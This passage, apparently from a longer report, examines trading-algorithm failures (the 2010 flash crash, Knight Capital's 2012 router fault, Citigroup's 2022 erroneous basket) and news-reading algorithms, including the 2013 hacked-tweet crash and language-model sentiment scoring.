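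This is theory, and Caballero describes his figures as illustrations, not estimates. In an earlier version, from January 2026, he reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, in which investors' optimism was rational but depended on everyone else staying optimistic. He called that version a "possibility argument". The description fits both versions, and neither is evidence that a bubble has made an economy permanently richer.

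### How long a price error has to last

One objection to worrying about trading algorithms is that their mistakes are usually brief, and a company's board would not cancel a planned factory because the share price was wrong for ten minutes.

In Caballero's investment equation, with his illustrative value of 0.4 for ψ and assuming his rates are annual, a valuation that is 10% too high adds about 3.8 percentage points a year to the growth of capital. If the error lasts two years, the company or economy ends up with about 8% more capital than it would have had. If it lasts ten minutes, the extra capital is less than one part in a million. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but no plausible value of ψ would make the ten-minute error matter.

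For investment and takeovers, then, the objection is right. It fails for the decisions that people or programs take at the moment they see the price:

| Channel | Roughly how long the error must last | What remains after the price recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Managers learn and change investment | Months or longer | Projects built or cancelled |
| A low price attracts a takeover | Weeks to years | A new owner |
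| The company issues shares or pays with them | Until the parties fix the terms, often days | More or fewer shares in other hands |
| Margin calls | Minutes to a day | Assets sold at the low price |
| Contracts settled on a price | The moment or minutes of measurement | The payment |

Brief pricing errors can also cause longer ones. If a ten-minute fall triggers margin calls, the resulting forced sales may hold the price down for days, long enough to affect a share issue due that week. Whether this happens depends mostly on how much the asset's holders have borrowed, which the developer of a trading algorithm cannot control and may not know.

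The objection also doesn't cover the possibility that algorithms change, day after day, the information that prices reflect, without any single error. Brian Weller examined this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018). An investor who spends months studying a company earns the money back by buying before the price rises. If fast programs detect the investor's orders and buy first, the research pays less and fewer people will do it.

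Weller measured how much of a share's movement around an earnings announcement came at the announcement. If a share gains 10% over the whole period, 6 points of it when the company publishes its results, traders had discovered less than half of the news beforehand. Across 54,879 quarterly observations of American stocks, the information in prices before announcements was 9% to 13% lower for each standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading.

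His result is consistent with the common finding that algorithms make prices more accurate, because programs can move public news into prices within milliseconds and still discourage research that would have uncovered new information. Bond and colleagues draw a related distinction between prices that forecast a company's value well and prices that reveal what a decision maker needs to know. For example, a manager learns nothing from a price that perfectly reflects the manager's own press release, because the manager already knew the news.

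Ye, Zheng and Zhu (2023) studied how this affects investment, using an experiment that American regulators began in 2016. It raised the smallest price step from one cent to five for the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies. Algorithmic trading in those shares declined, and the companies' investment became more sensitive to their share prices, as we would expect if managers could learn more from the prices. The larger step also made trading more expensive, so the decline in algorithmic trading may not fully explain the result. A reduction in the price step in 2001 appears to have raised company values, partly by making managers' pay a better incentive. Both findings can be true, because easier trading may strengthen the incentives of managers paid in shares while giving outsiders less reason to find out what those managers don't know.

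## How an execution algorithm helped cause the flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. This was far too short to change a company's investment plans, but long enough to trigger programs and standing instructions that react to prices at once. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, wrote the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They concluded that a simple execution algorithm, carrying out one fund's order, set off the crash when traders were already nervous. The exchange, several economists and, later, American prosecutors gave other explanations.

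### The order

A mutual fund company wanted to protect part of its $75 billion portfolio against a fall in share prices. The regulators did not name it, but the press widely reported that it was Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a trader who has sold E-Minis gains when the index falls. CME Group, a Chicago exchange company, runs the electronic order book for these contracts.

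The fund used a target-tracking execution algorithm, which aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded over the previous minute. The fund set no minimum price or minimum time for the sale.

The CFTC and SEC compared this with an earlier sale of similar size by the same fund. For that sale, the fund combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole order on May 6 took about 20 minutes.

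### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk by more than half. The algorithm began selling at 2:32 p.m. New York time. High-frequency traders and some longer-term investors bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought E-Minis, while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds all of them, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock exchanges.

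High-frequency traders rarely hold a position for long. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of them into the falling market. They then traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 standing buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the E-Mini had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

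At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange, called stop logic, halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Stop logic halts trading when waiting orders would otherwise set off a chain of trades that moves the price beyond a preset range, which was six index points for the E-Mini. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange did not match any of them. CME Group later reported that the market reopened 0.75 points higher and rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the next three minutes.

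Some individual shares kept falling. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many trading firms had held back from the stock market when prices crossed safety thresholds in their systems. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead. Many were stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a share falls to a certain price. With few real buyers left, exchanges matched some of the orders with *stub quotes*, placeholder bids as low as a penny that market makers posted only to meet a duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40, sold for one cent.

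Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 the E-Mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The exchanges cancelled the trades made at those extreme prices, but anyone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. Regulators soon introduced trading halts for individual shares.

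### Why the algorithm sold faster in a weaker market

The 9% rule uses volume as a sign of *liquidity*, which is how easily a trader can sell without moving the price. This is usually sensible, because a market with heavy trading tends to have many willing buyers. On May 6, however, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

Suppose the algorithm sells one contract to a fast trader, who sells it to a second fast trader, who sells it to a third, who sells it to a pension fund. Trading volume is now four contracts, but only the pension fund wanted to keep one. The algorithm counts all four when it calculates how much to sell next.

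A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how this can speed up the sales:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + m × sales this minute)

B is the volume that other people would have traded anyway, and m is the volume generated by each contract the algorithm sells. If B is 20,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm starts by selling 9% of that, the order proceeds as follows:

| m | Contracts sold per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
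|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays at 1,800 | About 42 minutes |
| 5 | Rises from 1,800 toward 3,273 | About 24 minutes |
| 10 | Rises from 1,800 toward 18,000 | About 10 minutes |
| 12 | Grows without limit | About 8 minutes |

If m is below 1/0.09, or about 11.1, the pace settles at 1,800 / (1 − 0.09m). If m is above that value, sales keep growing until the order runs out. The model leaves out prices and treats B and m as constants, so it cannot predict how far a market will fall. But it shows that limiting sales to a fixed share of trading does not set a fixed limit on their speed.

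The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, at roughly 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 in six or seven minutes afterward, at about 6,000 a minute. It sold fastest after 2:45, when prices were already rising. This fits a rule that ties selling to trading volume, but it also means that the speed of the selling cannot explain the crash unless buyers had also disappeared. The market absorbed the faster selling after the halt because buyers had returned.

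### What the high-frequency traders did

The best evidence on the fast traders comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had records of every E-Mini transaction from May 3 to May 6, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading patterns. They classed accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small as intermediaries, then labeled the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the other 190 or so as market makers. The high-frequency traders made up 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on May 6. The market makers' share went from 10% to 9%.

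The high-frequency traders stayed in the market during the crash, and their holdings rose and fell with the price from second to second much as they had on the days before. The relationship between the market makers' holdings and the price did change.

However, the fast traders could absorb very little of the selling. Their combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of all the intermediaries together never exceeded 6,000. While prices were falling, investors reducing their positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up positions bought. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of these extra contracts, which is how the selling pressure reached the stock market.

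High-frequency traders can do harm even without changing their behavior. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of the sales that executed immediately against standing buy orders. Their share was 55% just before the best buying price dropped and 15% just after. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fast traders "snipe" the orders of slower traders who haven't yet updated their prices. The pattern on May 6 was similar. A slow market maker who expects to lose money this way has a good reason to offer less in a falling market.

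Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious in describing the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. In a 2011 draft, they wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. By 2014, they wrote that the traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the version a journal accepted in 2016, they mainly reported that the traders' trading pattern did not change during the crash, and they avoided causal claims because prices and holdings influence each other. The three statements are compatible, but only the 2016 one follows directly from the data.

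### Was the order too small to matter?

The day after the regulators published their findings, CME Group (2010) objected that the fund's order was a legitimate hedge and too small to blame. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the three and a half minutes before the low point, when prices fell fastest, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market and a customer, but its figures are consistent with the regulators'.

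The 5% figure is a poor measure of the algorithm's effect. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, it would make only 4.5% of current sales while following its rule exactly. Total volume also included the contracts that fast traders were passing among themselves. A better comparison is with the gap between long-term selling and buying during the fall, which was 34,000 contracts. The algorithm sold about 35,000, enough to account for the entire gap.

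The square-root law of market impact gives a stronger reason for doubt. About 2.4 million E-Minis traded on a typical day that week, so the order was about 3% of daily volume. With a daily volatility of 1.5%, the law predicts that an order of this size would lower the price by about 0.3%. Doubling the volatility raises the predicted fall to only about 0.5%, and the actual fall was at least ten times as large.

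Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, found a similar mismatch when they compared five crashes with the predictions of their theory of market impact. The temporary price falls in the flash crash of 2010 and in a brief crash in 1987 were both larger than predicted, and they suggest that rapid selling was the reason. This need not contradict the finding that the speed of an order hardly affects its impact, because that finding concerned orders making up around 1% of trading or less in markets that were working normally, conditions very different from those of a fund that aims at 9% while buyers are leaving.

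Nanex, a market commentary firm, raised a different objection, claiming that the algorithm only placed limit orders and waited for buyers. If so, the algorithm never used up a standing buy order. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen analyzed the fund's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, according to Kirilenko and colleagues.

### When arbitrage stopped

A seller of E-Minis can normally reach buyers of shares as well, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the price fell so far because this link broke, leaving the fund to depend on buyers in the futures market itself.

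Yueshen reported in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares that showed this first were also the first to crash. By Yueshen's figures, at the widest gap traders could buy E-Minis for over 1% less than they could sell SPY for. That trade would have earned an arbitrageur more than $500 on each contract of roughly $50,000, before costs, so very few people can have been able or willing to make it. Yueshen gave the estimated cost to the fund as $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value.

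This explains why E-Minis stayed cheap compared with shares even during the recovery, when the algorithm was selling fastest. It doesn't explain why the arbitrageurs stopped. They may have had technical trouble, or the violent price movements may have made them doubt that they could complete both halves of the trade. If the price movements deterred them, the fund's selling could have helped cause the breakdown in arbitrage that then made its selling so damaging. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems fair for a study of a single event.

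### The dispute over toxic order flow

The regulators' account begins at 2:32, but buyers had been withdrawing for hours. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, proposed that market makers were responding to *toxic* order flow, meaning orders that tend to come from better-informed traders. They measured toxicity with a statistic called VPIN. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and calculates for each block

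imbalance = |volume started by buyers − volume started by sellers| / total volume

If buyers initiate trades for 30,000 contracts in a block of 50,000 and sellers initiate trades for the other 20,000, the imbalance is 10,000 out of 50,000, or 0.2. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. By this measure, toxicity rose in the hours and days before the crash. Easley and colleagues thought the crash might not have happened if market makers had stayed in the market, and they proposed a contract based on VPIN that would let market makers manage the risk.

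Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the flash crash*, disputed most of this. In their calculations, VPIN peaked after the crash instead of before it and was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. They attributed any predictive power it had mainly to a mechanical connection with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues replied in the same journal that their critics had attacked a method they did not recommend and conclusions they had not drawn.

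After this debate, it is unclear whether VPIN works as a warning signal. But the order book shows, independently of VPIN, that buyers were pulling back, and the toxicity theory offers a plausible reason why. The theory explains why the market was fragile at 2:32, but not why it collapsed at 2:45.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

Soon after the regulators' report, an industry analyst told WatersTechnology that nobody had manipulated the market. In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating E-Mini prices, including on the day of the crash.

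Sarao used *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. His program kept several large sell orders a little above the best selling price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw the large sell orders and lowered their prices, and Sarao profited from the movement with other trades. According to the authorities, his spoof orders were worth $170 million to $200 million for much of May 6, at least a fifth of all visible sell orders. He changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. The CFTC's enforcement director argued that Sarao had contributed to an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

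He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

He was guilty of spoofing, but the timing makes it unlikely that he caused the crash. His program cancelled the spoof orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same technique on many other days without a crash. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating its own review's finding that the futures market did not cause the crash. Spoofing may have helped to lower prices and deter buyers earlier in the afternoon, but it does not explain what happened after 2:41.

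Sarao's method still matters for judging systems that can take few kinds of action, because his program could mislead other traders with orders that never executed. The program also did what he wanted, whereas the fund's algorithm harmed the fund.

### Bostrom's reading of the crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He wrote that skilled professionals may give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, such as that volume is a good measure of liquidity. The program will keep following the instruction when the assumption fails, however absurd the results look to a person. Bostrom also noted that automation helped end the crash, because the stop logic acted faster than any person could have.

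The fund's algorithm fits the first part of this description well. It kept selling after nearly all the standing buy orders had gone, and nothing in CME Group's defense contradicts that. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, a second assumption also failed, that arbitrage would keep the price of E-Minis close to the price of the shares. The high-frequency traders' programs are another example, since they kept their holdings as small as usual when sellers needed buyers who would hold much more.

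It is less certain that following the instruction caused the crash. The order was large enough to account for the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers, but by ordinary measures of impact it should have moved the price by less than 1%. The rest of the fall depended on arbitrageurs and market makers who stopped trading, often for sensible reasons. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". The crash therefore better supports another lesson Bostrom drew from it, that simple components can interact in ways nobody expected.

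If the fund had set a lowest acceptable price, the algorithm would have stopped selling below it, whatever caused the fall, so the fund did not need to foresee how fast traders would inflate the volume. The fund had taken price and time into account in its earlier sale, but it left both out on May 6.

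## How faulty order software lost Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, New Jersey, traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares at the time. The fullest account of the accident is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

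### A router that lost count

Knight's router received each customer's order, called the parent order, and sent it to exchanges as one or more child orders. Suppose a customer wants 300 shares. The router might buy 100 with one child order and 200 with the next. A counter adds up the shares bought so far, and the router stops when the total reaches 300. Without the counter, the router could keep buying after the parent order was filled.

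The fault developed over nine years. Knight stopped using an old router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which disconnected it from Power Peg. They did not retest Power Peg, and the disconnection had no effect for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. Orders for the program carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that told the router to use the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe as long as the new code replaced the old code on every server. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and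 nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders one after another no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That was nearly 1,500 executions a second and almost 1.9 million shares per customer order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks (a net *long* position). In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back (a net *short* position).

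### Ninety-seven emails and a failed repair

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A separate group of orders, meant for trading before the open, had triggered these emails. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

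After the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to any customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed in about a second if they had grown at an even pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from, and the monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

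Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag activated that code there as well.

The technicians' guess was reasonable, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day. But disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew the cause.

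Each order also looked ordinary on its own. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so nearly all of the orders would have passed a check on the size of single orders. Knight's cap on prices did not apply to orders customers had sent before the open. The error was visible only in the total or in a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router, and Knight did not make that comparison. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the agency's rule on brokers' access to markets.

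### Where the money went

Knight first announced a loss of $440 million, which the journalist Nathaniel Popper (2012) put at $10 million a minute. The SEC later reported a loss of over $460 million, about 7% of the two positions combined. Because the long and short positions nearly balanced, a general rise or fall in the market would have hurt Knight very little. The firm probably lost most of the money through its own market impact. It pushed prices up as it bought and down as it sold, then had to trade in the opposite direction to close the positions, completing what Huberman and Stanzl call a round trip.

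Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built up large long positions rose by about 4% during the accident, and those in which it built up large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to their earlier levels. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

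Other traders took the opposite side of every one of these trades, and most of them kept their gains. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only at prices at least 30% away from the day's opening price, according to KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012). One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and briefly traded above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, according to the financial news site Mondo Visione, so anyone who sold to Knight at $4.60 kept the money.

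Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused. The Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that the SEC had become stricter about cancelling trades since the flash crash. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said in a statement that clear rules on cancellation had given the market certainty and that new trading halts for individual stocks had helped to limit the damage (SEC, 2012). That certainty was valuable to everyone who had traded with Knight in good faith, but the refusal to cancel more trades left Knight with nearly the whole loss, which it could not bear.

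### The rescue and the merger

Customers began sending their orders elsewhere on the first day. Knight Capital Group (2012) later acknowledged that the loss had caused a collapse of confidence and a shortage of cash that threatened its ability to continue. On August 6, six financial firms, including Jefferies, Blackstone and the trading firm Getco, invested $400 million in exchange for preferred shares that they could convert into about 267 million new ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Shareholders normally have to approve the sale of such a large part of a company, but the stock exchange waived this requirement because Knight's survival was at stake. In July 2013 Knight and Getco combined to form KCG Holdings.

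The lasting change came from the losses, which turned a brief fault into a permanent change in who owned a large broker.

The losses affected other investors too, because Knight was also a market maker. It oversaw trading in 524 stocks on the New York exchange, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. An earlier version of the Bogousslavsky study, *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents*, found that all the stocks for which Knight was the designated market maker became harder to trade for two days, until another market maker took over. This happened even in stocks the faulty router had hardly touched. A shortage of capital at Knight can explain this where the stray orders cannot, because a market maker short of capital has to offer to trade less.

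Bogousslavsky and colleagues found, using records of institutional trades, that large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected stocks also widened, by as much as a third. These costs were small compared with Knight's own loss.

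### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A more recent accident began with human error, and the program involved worked properly. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. Two British regulators describe what followed in separate reports, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm. Their main figures agree.

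The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the order's value, but the price feed it depended on was down, so the software used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

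A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which the trader could override, and did, all with one click. *Hard blocks*, which could not be overridden, stopped the largest individual orders. A last window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
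|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks that worked applied to individual orders of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. London had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, so it would have cancelled the entire basket. London's $100 million soft block on the total did go off, but its message showed no value because of the missing price data and appeared at the bottom of the 711 warnings.

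The FCA concluded that a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading would also have stopped all the orders. Citigroup applied this block only to orders sent straight to exchanges, not to those sent through its algorithms. Another control suspended Citigroup's trading in a stock once the price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

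Human monitoring did little better. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. When European share prices dropped, the covering team called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation, unaware that Citigroup was selling. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after selling began. A third team sent an email about the orders 20 minutes later.

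Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close. The regulators wrote that the sales "coincided" with this drop and did not claim that the sales caused all of it, but the timing suggests they probably caused much of it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators about £62 million in fines.

The execution algorithm probably kept the loss from being far larger. It spread the orders over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader intervened. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, this type of algorithm sizes its child orders by the historical pattern of trading. Citigroup's schedule therefore lacked the feedback from current volume that sped up the selling in the flash crash.

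### Accidents without an aim

Neither program had a goal beyond filling orders. Knight's router repeated an instruction because a counter was in the wrong place, and Citigroup's algorithm correctly carried out a mistaken instruction. When automatic controls suspended 242 of Citigroup's orders, the algorithm did not try to sell those shares another way. The two cases are therefore evidence of how much damage a program with access to an exchange can do, but they provide almost no evidence of how a program would behave if it pursued a goal of its own.

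The Knight and Citigroup programs did nothing except send orders. Knight's orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, by the SEC's count, and brought down Knight as an independent company. Citigroup's orders probably helped to push down share prices in several European countries for a few minutes. Checking individual orders did not prevent either accident. Each of Knight's orders was unremarkable, and Citigroup's checks let through $196 billion. Both firms lacked a binding limit on the total.

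A faulty or hostile program could cost more than the $460 million Knight lost, and that figure shouldn't be taken as typical. Accidents like Knight's cost the program's owner money, which gives the owner a strong reason to stop them and eventually leaves too little capital to continue. Neither limit applies to a program that makes money by distorting prices, because its owner profits and its capital grows.

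## Algorithms that trade on news, and what false reports do to prices

Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm acted on instructions from inside their own firms. Other trading programs also respond to text that outsiders write, such as news articles, company announcements and social media posts, which may be anonymous. These programs still only place, change and cancel orders, but which orders they send depends on that text.

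### From a sentence to an order

RavenPack, a company that sells machine-readable scores for news, processes every article on the Dow Jones Newswire. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to "Read" the News*, describe how the scoring works. Suppose the newswire reports that a company called Acme will buy another called Bolt, with advice from First Bank.

1. The software picks out the companies in the article: Acme, Bolt and First Bank.
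2. It gives each company a relevance score from 0 to 100. Acme and Bolt score 100 because the story is about them. A bank that only advises on a deal typically scores about 20.
3. It scores whether the news is good or bad for each company, from 0 (very bad) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very good).
4. Subscribers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears.
5. A subscriber's trading program compares the scores with thresholds. It might buy when relevance is at least 90, the cutoff RavenPack recommends, and sentiment is at least 70. If Bolt passes both tests, the program sends an order to buy Bolt shares.

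The program can trade without anyone reading the article first. *News-based trading strategies* (2018) reports that Thomson Reuters also scored how new each story was. This matters because prices probably already reflect old stories.

News can also make a program stop trading. In The Trade's *News analytics* (2007), an executive at Thomson Financial said that investment banks used news feeds for risk management, to warn them that they might need to suspend an algorithm or change its settings. If many programs cancel their orders after the same alarming headline, the next seller will push the price down further.

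### What language models changed

Early software scored news word by word. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) described services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that gave each word a sentiment value, which trading programs then added up. This method misreads a sentence like "Regulators dropped their fraud investigation", which is good news but contains negative words such as "dropped" and "fraud". A language model can usually classify the sentence correctly because it accounts for how the words relate.

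*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a standard financial word list on front-page news from the *Wall Street Journal*. ChatGPT's classification of the news helped predict later stock market returns. The share of bad news measured with the word list moved with the market at the time but did not predict later returns. Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, tested several models and the same word list on 965,375 American news articles from 2010 to 2023. The best model predicted returns with 74.4% accuracy.

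That figure is probably too high. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) warns that data contamination often spoils such tests, because a model may have learned from its training text what happened to a company after the article appeared. A fair test uses only news published after the model's training ended. The general conclusion that language models interpret financial text better than word lists do is safer than any particular accuracy figure.

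Language models can also replace the whole chain of scores and thresholds. A developer can give a model prices and news and have it decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The developer then has no written threshold to inspect. This approach is more flexible but slower. Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that earlier trading agents, which call a model many times, need minutes for each decision; RavenPack's subscribers could have traded long before that.

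### The hacked tweet of April 2013

On April 23, 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. New York time, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press' Twitter account posted the false message "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." International Business Times reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1% within seconds, from 14,699 to 14,555. Gold rose briefly, the dollar slipped against the yen, and share prices fell in Canada and Brazil. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and the Dow returned to its earlier level within minutes.

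Reuters estimated that the fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* put it at $121 billion. Both figures measure the change in the market value of all the companies in the index, although only a small part of their shares changed hands. The people who lost money were those who sold near the bottom, and those who bought from them gained.

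Some commentators blamed news-reading programs. Eric Hunsader, whose firm, Nanex, had also studied the 2010 flash crash, thought that people had made the first trades and that programs designed to follow price movements then joined the selling. He told Gandel that high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the message. Most news-reading programs respond within milliseconds, and many follow only scheduled announcements such as the monthly jobs figures.

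The 15-second gap is good evidence that the fastest programs didn't start the fall. Slower programs could have started it, such as one that waits for other accounts to repeat a message before it sells. The gap also doesn't show how much of the fall was due to programs that never processed the message and only reacted to falling prices.

Karppi and Crawford warn in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it difficult to establish what caused what. Karppi told R&D World that outsiders find it "almost impossible" to know exactly what particular financial algorithms do. He also called the crash an example of algorithms working as designed, but by his own argument outsiders cannot check that claim.

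### When the software misreads an article

Normally, nobody can separate the effect of a news score from the effect of the news itself, since a good score usually accompanies good news. Von Beschwitz and colleagues partly solved this problem by using errors in RavenPack's software, which sometimes misidentified the companies an article concerned. Later versions corrected these errors. RavenPack gave the researchers both the scores that traders had received at the time and the scores that the 2012 version of its software assigned to the same articles. They treated the 2012 scores as correct.

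The first test used articles that the old software had wrongly flagged as highly relevant to a company. After RavenPack began selling its sentiment scores in April 2009, the price moved about half a basis point further in the direction of the score in the first five seconds than it had for similar articles before that date. A person can't read an article and trade on it that quickly. Half a basis point is 0.005%, or a quarter of a cent on a $50 share. The price began to return after about 30 seconds, and most of the movement was gone within two minutes. The estimated reversal was about as large as the initial movement, but it was not statistically significant.

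This comparison has a weakness, because fast trading was growing over the same years for other reasons. The researchers' second test avoids the problem. It compares relevant articles that the old software flagged correctly with relevant articles that it missed, in the same period. The table gives the difference between the two groups, with the years before RavenPack sold the scores as a check:

| Extra reaction to correctly flagged articles | Before April 2009 | After |
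|---|---|---|
| Share of the two-minute price movement that came in the first 5 seconds | −0.01 percentage points | +1.3 percentage points |
| Share of the two-minute trading volume that came in the first 5 seconds | +0.02 percentage points | +0.5 percentage points |
| Price change in the direction of the sentiment score, first 5 seconds | +0.11 basis points | +0.45 basis points |

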